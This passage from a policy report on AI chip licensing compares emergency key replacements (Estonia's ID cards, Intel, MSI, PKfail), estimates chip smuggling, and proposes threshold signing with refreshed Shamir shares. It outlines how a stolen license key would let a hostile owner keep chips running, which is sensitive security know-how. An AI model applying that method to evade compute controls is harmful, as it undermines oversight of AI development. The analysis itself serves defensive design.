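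Intel has needed this procedure more than once. In August 2018, researchers disclosed the Foreshadow attack and showed that they could extract attestation keys from Intel processors. Intel responded with new microcode and a recovery. In 2020, other researchers used the SGAxe attack to extract keys from processors that Intel's service still rated as trustworthy. Intel does not appear to publish how many processors complete each recovery.

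A recovery works only if the update stops the attack and the secret in the fuses is still safe. No update can stop TEE.fail, so an attacker could extract a processor's new key the same way as its old one.

### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to sign contracts, see medical records and vote online. A chip on each card holds private keys. In 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found a flaw in the software that chips made by the German company Infineon used to generate RSA keys. The software chose prime numbers from a much smaller set than it should have, so an attacker could compute a private key from the public one. The researchers estimated that this would cost tens of thousands of dollars for a 2048-bit key, the size used on the Estonian cards. An attacker could therefore have copied a chosen person's key, but copying the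 whole country's keys would have been expensive.

The researchers warned Estonia on August 30, and the government told the public on September 5. About 750,000 cards had the flaw, in a country of 1.3 million people. Engineers could repair the cards without replacing them because their chips could also generate elliptic-curve keys, which the flaw did not affect. Cardholders could update their cards at home with a card reader or at a government office. The card then generated new keys, and the state certified them.

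On the night of November 3, the government suspended the certificates of the cards that had not yet been updated. That was 65 days after the first warning and a few weeks after researchers had made the flaw public. So many people tried to update at once that the service struggled, and the authorities gave priority to doctors and others whose work depended on the cards. By the deadline at the end of March 2018, people had updated around half a million cards, or roughly two-thirds of the total. Most of the remaining cards belonged to people who did not use them online.

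Estonia could block the old keys quickly because the state ran the service used to check whether a certificate was valid. Suspending the certificates took effect everywhere at once and required no change to the cards. A licensing authority could not block keys this way for chips that check licenses on their own, although it could for attestation keys. Estonia was also fortunate that the cards supported a second kind of signature. If they had supported only the flawed kind, it would have had to replace every card.

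### Leaked firmware keys at MSI and in PKfail

In April 2023, the Taiwanese computer maker MSI disclosed that intruders had broken into its systems. A ransomware group then published stolen files. The security company Binarly found private keys among them, including keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products and keys for Intel Boot Guard on 116 products. With Boot Guard, the PC's hardware checks the first piece of firmware before running it.

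MSI could put a new firmware-signing key into an update, but it could not change the Boot Guard keys on PCs it had already sold. Those PCs hold a hash of the manufacturer's key in fuses, with no spare slot for a replacement. They will keep accepting firmware signed with the leaked key for as long as they work. PC owners still have some protection because an attacker must first find a way to write forged firmware to the PC, whereas the owner of an AI chip could deliberately write forged firmware to their own chip.

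In July 2024, Binarly disclosed a different failure, which it named PKfail. Manufacturers had sold hundreds of PC and server models with test versions of the platform key, the highest key in Secure Boot. The firmware supplier AMI had created these test keys as samples, and some had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. Each manufacturer should have replaced the sample with its own key, but several shipped the same one. Someone had also posted the private half of one test key on a public code-sharing site. Binarly found affected models from 2012 to 2024.

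With that private key, an attacker who already controlled a PC's operating system could approve a new key exchange key and then allow any startup software to run. Microsoft needs manufacturers to use this same power to complete its own key replacement. Unlike the Boot Guard keys, a platform key sits in rewritable memory, so a manufacturer can replace it with a firmware update and a skilled owner can replace it by hand. But unsupported models may never get an update, and many owners don't know they need one.

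Test keys reached customers despite AMI's warning because nobody checked for them before sale. A licensing authority could inspect sample chips from each production batch and reject any that trusted a test key. Checking before sale would cost little, whereas a test key in fuses would be as hard to remove afterward as MSI's.

### Planned and emergency replacements compared

| Case | Type | Time taken | Share completed | What remained |
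|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot certificates | Planned | Guidance in June 2025; still in progress in late 2026 | No overall figure published | PCs with faulty firmware or no manufacturer support |
| DNSSEC root key, 2018 | Planned | Over 26 months from new key to revocation of the old | Over 95% of reporting resolvers about 500 days after publication | In July 2026, 3.5% still listed the revoked key |
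| DNSSEC root key, 2026 | Planned | About 32 months, if revocation happens on schedule | Over 95% of reporting resolvers before the change | Some routers and mail servers failed |
| Intel attestation keys | Emergency | Varies with each flaw | No overall figure published | Processors without the update, whose reports others can reject |
| Estonian identity cards | Emergency | 65 days to suspension; 7 months to the final deadline | About two-thirds of cards | Mostly cards that people did not use online |
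| MSI Boot Guard keys | Emergency | No replacement possible | None | All affected PCs |
| PKfail platform keys | Emergency | Depends on each manufacturer | No overall figure published | Models without a firmware update |

Estonia's emergency replacement was much faster than either change of the root key, but it interrupted service for people who had not updated. The root key's operators chose to wait for years so that almost nobody would lose service. If a license key were stolen, waiting would let the thief run more chips, so an authority would probably have to accept a schedule closer to Estonia's.

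Speed also depended on decisions made long before the emergency, because Estonia's cards and Intel's processors had a way to receive new keys but MSI's PCs did not.

### How an AI chip fleet differs

AI chips would be easier to update than PCs or routers in several ways. There are probably millions of them, but large companies own many thousands each, so a modest number of phone calls could reach the owners of most of the chips. The root key's operators often know a resolver only by its internet address and have no one to call. Data centers also employ staff who test updates, schedule restarts and keep inventories. Professionally run systems can still fail, as two internet providers may have in 2018 and some mail servers did in 2026, but their mistakes are easier to find and correct.

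AI chips are valuable enough to justify more effort per device. Few manufacturers would send a technician to update a $100 router, but a visit costing $200 per chip would add less than 1% to the price of a $30,000 accelerator. An authority could reasonably require a visit for chips that failed to update remotely. However, owners are also more cautious with expensive hardware, and a cloud company might want to test new firmware for weeks before installing it on chips worth billions of dollars.

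The largest difference is that some chip owners would have a reason to refuse the update. People who didn't update their PCs, routers or identity cards mostly forgot, didn't know or had no update available. They gained nothing from keeping the old key, and Estonian cardholders lost access to online services until they updated. An honest chip owner would be in a similar position, because the authority would eventually issue licenses only under the new key. An owner with a supply of forged licenses wouldn't need the authority's licenses, and the forged ones would stop working once the update was installed.

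For chips, the risk left by a 95% completion rate would therefore depend on who owned the remaining 5%. In a fleet of a million, 50,000 chips would still trust the stolen key. They might pose little danger if they were scattered among thousands of careless owners, but one hostile owner who held them all and ran them at 40% of an H100's capacity could complete about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days. That is five times the size of the training run that Shavit's inspections were meant to catch.

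## Chips that are offline or in hostile hands

A replacement key protects a chip only if someone delivers the key and the owner installs it. Some chips miss replacements because they are in warehouses, repair shops, or isolated data centers whose owners would gladly update them. Smugglers have taken others to places the authority doesn't know about, and still others belong to hostile states, meaning states that openly refuse to follow the authority.

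| Group | Why the chip misses the update | Is its location known? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, willing owner | No network connection | Yes | Courier or one-way data link |
| In storage or repair | No power | Yes, if the inventory is current | Update before the chip enters service |
| Smuggled | The owner is hiding it | No | Find it, then seize it or cut off support |
| Held by a hostile state | The owner refuses | Often | Outside pressure, or waiting |

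### Deliveries to isolated data centers

Under Petrie's 2024 design, one round trip by courier can be enough to replace the key on offline chips. The courier brings the new firmware, licenses signed with the new key, and a random number from the authority. Staff install the firmware, restart the chips and load the licenses. Each chip then signs an attestation containing the random number, and the courier takes the attestations back to the authority.

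Some sites don't allow memory sticks, which can bring malicious software in or carry secrets out. A data diode pointing inward can deliver the firmware and licenses, but the attestations still have to get out. The site could install a second diode pointing outward, or its security staff could read the attestations before releasing them. The security blocks in the 2025 design would need an outward route for every license, because they send out a new random number before each one. Petrie suggests using satellite links or transporting storage devices if the usual connection fails.

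An inspector could also bring the update. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says the bill would allow periodic on-site audits for isolated data centers. An auditor who came to check that the chips were there could then watch staff install the new key.

The authority needs an inventory to know when the job is finished. If a site has 10,000 chips and 9,940 return valid attestations, someone has to find out whether the other 60 are broken, in a storeroom or gone.

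### Chips in storage and repair

A large share of AI chips may be waiting for installation at any given time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were operating, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. Between 20% and 40% of the computing power sold would then have been idle. A single stockpile can be very large. Reuters reported that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China, according to Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*

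A stored chip does no harm until someone turns it on, but it will still trust the old key when they do. The manufacturer can update its own stock before shipping, and a repair shop can install the new key before it returns a board. Distributors would find this harder, because they would have to unpack and power up servers they only planned to resell. They could leave the update to honest buyers, who need it to use the authority's new licenses. But chips that still trust a stolen key are worth more to thieves, so warehouses should guard them more closely until they are updated.

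The inventory has to follow each chip from owner to owner. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends making a single organization responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even if it changes hands several times. That organization could be the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the chip designers or trusted third parties. The recommendation is for location checks, but an authority could use the same list to replace keys.

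### How many chips smugglers have taken

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the allegations in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false claims and undetected cases to get a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China's gray market by how much each one sold, which gave about 700,000. The range is wide mainly because investigators may detect anywhere from 10% to 80% of smuggling.

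Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that work to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI used parts of it in its gray-market model. An error in the CNAS assumptions could therefore affect all three estimates.

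Trade records offer a separate way to check for smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap suggests smuggling but doesn't show how much occurred, because countries' trade figures rarely match exactly and the category includes servers without restricted chips.

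The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Epoch AI equates OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts to about 1.7 million H100s. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is about 1.3 million H100s, near the top of Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis bases its figure partly on private sources, which outsiders can't check.

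Chris McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, could not or would not tell the Senate on December 3, 2026 how many chips had gone to China.

Even a manufacturer can struggle to account for one customer's chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in a late-2025 audit, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. An authority with the same gap in its inventory would not know whether the roughly 50,000 missing chips needed updates or an investigation.

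A hostile state may also hold chips it bought legally. Before the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, China had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. An authority could use sales records to identify who had bought such chips, but it could not make the buyers install a new key if their government forbade it.

### Why expiring licenses fail against a stolen key

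Licenses expire because an authority can't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. Petrie calls the 2025 design a deadman's switch because the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. A smuggler who hides the chip still needs a new license to keep it running.

An owner who has the stolen license key can produce that license. The chip then goes through the following cycle:

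1. The authority releases an update that replaces the old key, and the owner doesn't install it.
2. The chip's allowance runs out.
3. The owner signs a new license with the stolen key and leaves out any minimum firmware version.
4. The chip checks the signature against the old verification key, which it still trusts, and resumes work.

The owner can repeat steps 2 to 4 for as long as the chip works. The authority can announce the theft, stop using the key and publish a revocation, but the chip receives the revocation only if the owner passes it on. The exposure window ends only when the owner installs the update, so with an uncooperative owner it lasts for the rest of the chip's life.

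Shorter licenses would not help. If licenses lasted an hour, the owner of 10,000 chips would have to sign 240,000 licenses a day, which an ordinary computer could do in minutes. Protection against tampering would not help either. Petrie and Aarne propose putting an AI chip in an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if someone tries to break in, but an owner with the license key doesn't need to break in.

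An attacker with the stolen key can also get around forced updates. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module that would block a chip unless its firmware and license were up to date. But if an isolated chip relied on licenses for notice of updates, the attacker could forge licenses that omitted the notice, and the module would not block the chip for outdated firmware.

### When the stolen key is not enough

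This argument assumes that the chip's owner can get forged licenses, that the stolen key alone is enough to make them, and that the chip can work without outside help. If any of these is false, the authority may still be able to stop the chip.

#### The thief keeps the key private

Most smugglers would have no connection to whoever stole the key. If the thief uses it only for their own data center, everyone else's smuggled chips still stop working when their licenses expire. A government with a stolen key might keep it secret because any forged license it gave away could end up with an investigator.

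The thief could also sell licenses without handing over the key. Buyers would then depend on the thief for every renewal, so the authority could stop all their chips by shutting down the thief. Publishing the key would be much worse, because every owner whose chips trusted it could forge licenses. Theft for profit can still lead to publication, as it did when a ransomware group published MSI's files.

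#### The chip needs another signature

A thief with only the license key can't run a chip that also requires someone else's signature. One way to add this requirement is to split the signing power among several parties. Another is the expiring firmware that Aarne and Petrie propose, which would eventually stop or restrict even a hidden chip.

An authority could get a similar effect by limiting how long a license key is useful. Suppose a higher key certifies the current license key only for licenses numbered 1 to 52, each good for at most a week. A chip that has already used 41 licenses could run on forgeries for another 11 weeks, and one that has used none could run for a year. After that, the chip would need a certificate for the next license key, which the thief can't sign. This would work on chips that permanently record the highest license number they have used, but not on the main blocks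 in Petrie's 2025 design, which lose all stored data when they lose power.

A transparency log could also block forged licenses. If chips accept only licenses published in the log, the log's operator can stop accepting licenses signed with the stolen key once honest owners have moved to the new one. A hidden chip would then get no usable licenses, even though it had received no notice of the theft, unless the thief had also compromised the log and enough witnesses.

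These protections have to be in the chip before a key is stolen, because an owner who refuses a new key will also refuse an update that adds a second signature.

#### The chip depends on a remote service

A chip could be built to contact a server before it starts work. If the server proves its identity with the same license key that was stolen, the thief can imitate it. If the server uses a different key, the thief must steal that one too, so the server is in effect a second signer.

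A server that does part of the chip's work is harder to imitate. It might hold a piece of software that the chip needs but never receives. The server's operator could then cut off a hostile owner by refusing to do that work. However, isolated data centers could not use such chips, and other customers might not accept expensive hardware that stops working whenever a distant server does.

### Finding the chips

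If a stolen key can keep a chip running, the authority has to find the chip or make it less useful. CSET compared five ways of locating chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation methods such as GPS and timed network signals (pings). It judged each method by how verifiable, accurate, secure, and repeatable it was. Only physical inspections and pings passed.

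A CSET report recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up on suspicious results. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

CSET also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that get too little attention. It expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, and considers their own cost feasible but non-trivial. Feldgoise told Tavenner that it would be impossible to prevent all smuggling, and that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

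If a smuggler disconnects a chip, the authority would know that it had stopped answering but not where it had gone. The Chip Security Act would not require the chip to stop working, because it explicitly does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's function, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. An owner with forged licenses could therefore fail every location check and keep computing. Even so, by listing the chips that had stopped answering, the authority could see how many might still trust the old key.

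Owners can also fake a location check if they extract the chip's attestation key and move it to a device in the right place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

Physical trackers don't depend on the chip. US authorities have hidden them in some shipments at high risk of diversion, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Trackers could lead investigators to chips before anyone turns the chips on, but only in shipments that officials already suspect.

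### Seizing chips and cutting off support

Seizing stolen chips ends the problem for those chips, but the known cases so far are small compared with the estimated total. In December 2025, the US Justice Department said it had shut down a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or less than 1% of Epoch AI's central estimate. A foreign authority could also expect little help from police in China, where Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal.

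The authority can tell others to reject attestations from chips that still trust the old key. This would put pressure on a cloud company whose customers want proof that their data is safe, or on a country that has to show it is keeping a treaty. It wouldn't affect an owner who uses the chips privately and so doesn't need to prove anything.

Manufacturers could make new drivers and software tools work only with firmware that rejects the stolen key. The owner would then have to choose between running newer software and using forged licenses. But the software already installed would keep working, and a state with good engineers could modify it or write its own.

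Refusing repairs would put pressure on an owner only slowly. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 0.45% a year, an owner who could get no replacements would lose only about 2.2% of their chips in five years. Harsh conditions or poor maintenance could raise the failure rate, but the owner could also take parts from one broken server to fix another.

Governments have more influence over chips that an adversary only rents, because the company that owns them can turn them off. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. In November 2026, the United States introduced a rule that bars Chinese users from renting large quantities of the chips they are not allowed to buy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A licensing authority could similarly have cloud companies refuse service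 to a state that would not update its own chips.

The authority could give owners who want more chips another reason to cooperate by blocking new sales to any company or country that had not proved its existing chips had the new key. This would be a serious threat to a growing cloud company, but it would not sway a state that already cannot buy chips legally.

### Waiting for the chips to age

Captured chips become less important as the world builds newer ones. If total computing power doubles every *D* months and the captured chips neither fail nor increase in number, a starting share *s*<sub>0</sub> falls after *t* months to

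*s*(*t*) = *s*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−*t*/*D*</sup>.

Emberson and Owen found a doubling time of 10 months for Nvidia chips. At that rate, a captured 5% share would fall to one eighth of its size, or about 0.6%, after three doublings (30 months).

The latest estimate of growth is slightly higher. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. With a doubling time of nine months, the 5% share falls to about 0.5%.

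You's figure measures growth in new sales, but the formula uses growth in all installed chips. This makes little difference to the result. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025. If sales then grew 2.5-fold each year and no chips were retired, the stock would be about 11 times as large after 30 months, and the captured share would still be about 0.5%.

Earlier growth was faster. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* measures the pace across all major chip designers since 2022. Growth may slow further. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a slowdown in recent sales, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

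| Growth of total computing power | A 5% share after 30 months |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months (measured since 2022) | 0.3% |
| Doubles every 9 months (latest, from quarterly sales) | 0.5% |
| Doubles every 10 months (Nvidia chips) | 0.6% |
| Doubles every 18 months (hypothetical slowdown) | 1.6% |

For some work, such as running AI agents, old chips fall behind even faster. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. If that growth continued, the captured chips' share of that capacity would fall from 5% to about 0.1% in 30 months.

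But the captured chips don't slow down. Five percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is one million. At 40% of their peak speed, they could perform about 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 30 days, a hundred times as many as the training run that Shavit's inspections were meant to catch. Thirty months later, they could still perform nearly as many in the same time.

Waiting therefore helps most if the danger is that a hostile owner will keep up with the leading AI developers, though even then it takes years. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a chip generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches, and they expect this to take longer if growth slows. Waiting helps much less if the danger is a model that needs only a fixed amount of computing, such as one that could help design a weapon, because the same chips could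 produce more capable models as training methods improve.

The captured share shrinks only if new chips don't trust the stolen key. With computing power doubling every nine months, a manufacturer that took nine months to change the key in its production line would roughly double the computing power that the stolen key could unlock. If the keys were replaceable, the manufacturer could prevent this by updating new chips before shipping them. If the keys were fixed in the wiring, it would have to stop selling the affected chips until it had built replacements with a different key.

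## Splitting keys to limit or repair a theft

A chip owner who has a stolen copy of the whole license key and refuses updates can run the chip for as long as the hardware lasts. An authority can make the key harder to steal by dividing the power to sign among several holders, such as agencies in different countries. In quorum signing, a signature is valid only if at least *k* of the *n* holders take part.

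### Separate signatures or one joint signature

Each holder can have its own complete private key. The chip then stores all *n* verification keys and counts the valid signatures from different holders, as in the procedure Petrie and Aarne propose for firmware updates. Alternatively, each holder can have a share of a single private key, and any *k* of them can use their shares to produce one joint signature. The chip then stores one verification key, checks one signature, and can't determine how many parties took part.

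Cryptographers call joint signing a threshold scheme. The US standards agency NIST is collecting designs, and *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requires that joint signatures pass the same check as ordinary ones. An authority could therefore adopt joint signing without updating any chips, but anyone who had already copied the undivided key could still use it.

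Separate signatures take up more space than a joint signature. Three ML-DSA-87 signatures come to about 14 kilobytes, compared with 4.6 for one. But each holder can use a different signature scheme, so an attacker who breaks one scheme can forge only the signatures of the holders who use it, whereas breaking the scheme behind a joint signature lets the attacker forge the whole signature.

### Signing without assembling the key

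Suppose three of five holders must take part. In Shamir secret sharing, a common way to divide a key, the private key *d* becomes the constant term of a formula with two random coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = *d* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> (mod *q*).

Here *q* is a large prime, and "mod *q*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *q*. Holder 1 receives *f*(1), holder 2 receives *f*(2), and so on. Any three shares determine the formula and therefore *d*. Two shares are consistent with every possible *d*, so a thief who has only two learns nothing about the key.

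As a small example, let *q* = 31, *d* = 7, *a*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *a*<sub>2</sub> = 3. The five shares are 12, 23, 9, 1 and 30. Holders 1, 2 and 3 could recover the key by computing 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 9 = −24, which equals 7 mod 31. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which holders take part.

The holders should never actually do this calculation, because the computer that did it would have the whole key. Several signature schemes instead let them work with a value of the form *y* + *cd*, where *c* depends on the message and *y* is a secret random number for one signature. The holders share *y* in the same way as *d*. Each computes *z<sub>i</sub>* = *y<sub>i</sub>* + *cd<sub>i</sub>* from their own shares, and a coordinator combines the results:

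3*z*<sub>1</sub> − 3*z*<sub>2</sub> + *z*<sub>3</sub> = *y* + *cd* (mod *q*).

The coordinator gets the value needed for the signature without seeing *d*.

*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026) adapts this method to ML-DSA, one of the quantum-resistant schemes whose signatures Caliptra chips can check. Three of five holders can produce a standard signature in 6 to 22 milliseconds, depending on the version. The fastest version relies on a coordinator inside protected hardware, and the TEE.fail attack is a reason to distrust such hardware. The slower versions don't need it. At 22 milliseconds each, signing a million licenses one after another would take about six hours, plus network delays if the holders are on different continents.

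The key is also vulnerable while it is being created. Kao relies on a trusted dealer who generates the key and hands out the shares, so a thief who steals the key from the dealer doesn't need any of the holders' shares. Holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly, and some of the teams in NIST's project are working on ways to do so. By October 2026, NIST had 60 preview write-ups, including some on joint versions of ECDSA, ML-DSA and hash-based signatures. The full submissions were still to come, so an authority that wanted joint signing soon would have to choose a design before NIST had finished evaluating the submissions.

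### Refreshing the shares

A thief could steal one holder's share this year and another's the next. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) addresses this by having the holders renew their shares regularly without changing the key. Shares stolen before a renewal are useless afterward unless the thief already has *k* of them.

To refresh their shares, the holders add a second random formula that has no constant term. In the toy example, this could be *u*(*x*) = 5*x* + 2*x*<sup>2</sup>. Since *u*(0) = 0, the key is still 7, but every share changes:

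| Holder | Old share | Amount added (mod 31) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| 2 | 23 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 1 | 21 | 22 |
| 5 | 30 | 13 | 12 |

The new shares of holders 1, 2 and 3 give 3 × 19 − 3 × 10 + 11 = 38, which is again 7 mod 31. A thief who combined the old shares of holders 1 and 2 with the new share of holder 3 would get 9, the wrong key.

The verification key depends only on *d*, so it also stays the same. The holders can therefore refresh their shares without contacting any chips. This protects even unreachable chips, and it works for Petrie's 2025 design, in which nobody can change the verification key. Separate signatures don't allow this kind of repair, because one holder's stolen private key counts toward the quorum on each chip until that chip stops trusting the matching verification key.

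*Pivot* (2026) describes a different cryptographic tool that uses the same kind of refresh, with safeguards against dishonest holders. Every holder contributes a random formula, so the refresh doesn't depend on trusting any single holder. The format of these formulas has no place for a constant term, which prevents a holder from changing the key. If a licensing authority's key were changed this way, chips would reject every later signature.

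Refreshing the shares fails once a thief has *k* of them from the same period, which is enough to reconstruct the key. Later refreshes don't help because they don't change the key. The authority would have to replace the key on its chips, and any chips it couldn't reach would stay exposed.

A thief can steal shares from the same period at different times. If three holders each forgot to delete a backup from March, a thief could collect the backups years later and assemble the key. *Pivot* therefore requires honest holders to erase their old shares after each refresh, but outsiders can't easily check that every copy is gone. An intruder who remains in a holder's system during a refresh can also steal the new share.

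### The chance of losing three shares

Suppose each of five holders has an independent 5% chance of theft in a given year, and they refresh their shares once a year. The chance that thieves rob at least three of them in the same year is

10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%. A single holder with the whole key would have a 5% chance of losing it, about 43 times as high. The calculation also assumes that the stolen shares all reach the same thief.

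The benefit of refreshing grows over the life of a chip:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key within five years |
|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 22.6% |
| Three of five, never refreshed | 8.0% |
| Three of five, refreshed yearly | 0.58% |
| Three of five, refreshed monthly | 0.005% |

The monthly figure is optimistic because it assumes that intruders leave before the next refresh. The intruders at the Russian software developer controlled its signing server for months and could have collected several sets of shares in that time.

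### Holders with the same weaknesses

Thefts are unlikely to be independent, because the five holders may buy the same model of hardware security module, run the same signing software or hire the same contractor. If there is a 1% yearly chance that a shared flaw exposes all five, the total risk rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Adding holders with the same equipment would not reduce that 1%. Using different suppliers would reduce it, but the holders would then have to maintain several versions of the software and keep them compatible.

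A theft from Ronin, the blockchain behind the game Axie Infinity, shows that a quorum may involve very few organizations. Ronin released customers' funds only if five of its nine validators, the computers that approve transactions, had signed. One company, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, an attacker gained control of those four and a fifth run by another organization, Axie DAO. On March 23, 2022, the attacker forged two withdrawals, which The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) values at $600 million in total.

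Suppose each organization has an independent 5% chance of key theft per year. If nine separate organizations had run the validators, the chance of losing five keys in a year would have been about 0.003%. With one company running four validators and five others running one each, the chance would be about 1.1%, assuming one break-in exposes all four of the company's keys, because an attacker would need only that company and one other. An authority should therefore count how many organizations a thief would have to break into, and treat two agencies that share an IT department as one.

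Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis responded by raising the requirement to eight of nine signatures. An attacker with the company's four keys would then need four more. However, losing any two keys would stop all withdrawals.

### Separate keys for batches of chips

An authority can also limit a theft by giving each batch of chips a different license key, as Petrie suggests. If five million chips are in 50 equal batches, a thief who steals one key can license only 100,000 chips. Those chips could still perform about 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a month.

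The limit disappears if the authority keeps all 50 keys together, which is tempting because it has to sign licenses for every batch each week. Splitting each key into shares doesn't restore the limit if the same five people hold shares of all 50, since a thief who robs three holders gets every key. Dividing the keys among five independent sites would limit a single break-in to ten batches, or a million chips.

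Batches make the worst theft smaller but don't reduce the average loss. If a single key covers five million chips and has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, the average yearly loss is 50,000 chips. Fifty independently stored keys with the same 1% chance each give the same average, but the chance of losing at least one key in a year rises to about 39%. The authority would have to investigate and repair small thefts more often, but the risk of losing the whole fleet would be much lower.

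The manufacturer also has to prevent owners from moving chips between batches. In Petrie's 2024 design, each batch's firmware contains the key that verifies its licenses. If someone steals the license key for batch 7, the owner of a batch 3 chip could load the genuine batch 7 firmware, and the chip would then accept forged batch 7 licenses. To prevent this, each chip needs a permanent batch number that it checks before loading firmware. The 2025 design avoids the problem by fixing the verification key in the chip's wiring, but the manufacturer must change the circuit layout for every new key.

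### What the holders can detect

Splitting a key gives more people a chance to notice misuse. A thief with two of the three necessary shares still has to ask another holder to take part, and that holder can refuse and warn the others. Any two groups of three holders also overlap, as groups of log witnesses do, so at least one holder will notice if someone requests two different licenses with the same number for one chip.

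The holders' records also make it easier to convince outsiders that a license is forged, because no single organization can delete an entry from all of them. If three of five independent holders must approve each license, and each holder keeps a list of requests, every genuine license should be on at least three lists. A license on none of them is strong evidence of a theft, unless several holders have falsified their records.

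This works only if the holders check what they sign. If their computers approve whatever the authority sends, an intruder in the authority's systems can collect joint signatures without stealing any shares. One of Kao's versions gives people a few minutes to approve each request, which would suit firmware releases but not a million licenses a day. For licenses, the holders' computers could apply simple rules, such as one license per chip per week and none for chips reported stolen.

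A thief who has assembled three shares can sign on any computer without sending the holders a request, so the holders see nothing. The joint signature also doesn't reveal whose shares were stolen. Separate signatures would at least show whose keys the thief had used, so investigators would know where to start. But an accused holder would struggle to prove that it had not signed the license itself. Petrie and Aarne note that proving this would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the holder's key.

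The Ronin theft also shows that records help detect a theft only if someone checks them. The forged withdrawals were on a public blockchain, but the company discovered them only six days later, after a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. Automatically comparing withdrawals with customers' requests might have revealed the theft within minutes.

### Delays, deadlock and lost shares

Requiring more signatures makes theft harder, but it also lets fewer holders bring licensing to a halt. For five holders with the same independent 5% yearly risk, the trade-off is as follows:

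| Signatures needed | Yearly chance that thieves can sign | Missing holders that stop licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1 |

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to cancel the result of its own election because decrypting the votes required key parts from all three trustees, and one of them, Moti Yung, lost his, according to Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Yung is one of the cryptographers who proposed share refresh in 1995, so even experts can make this mistake. The association reran the election and let any two of the three trustees decrypt the votes. An authority that lost a license key fixed in its chips' wiring could not switch to a new key so easily.

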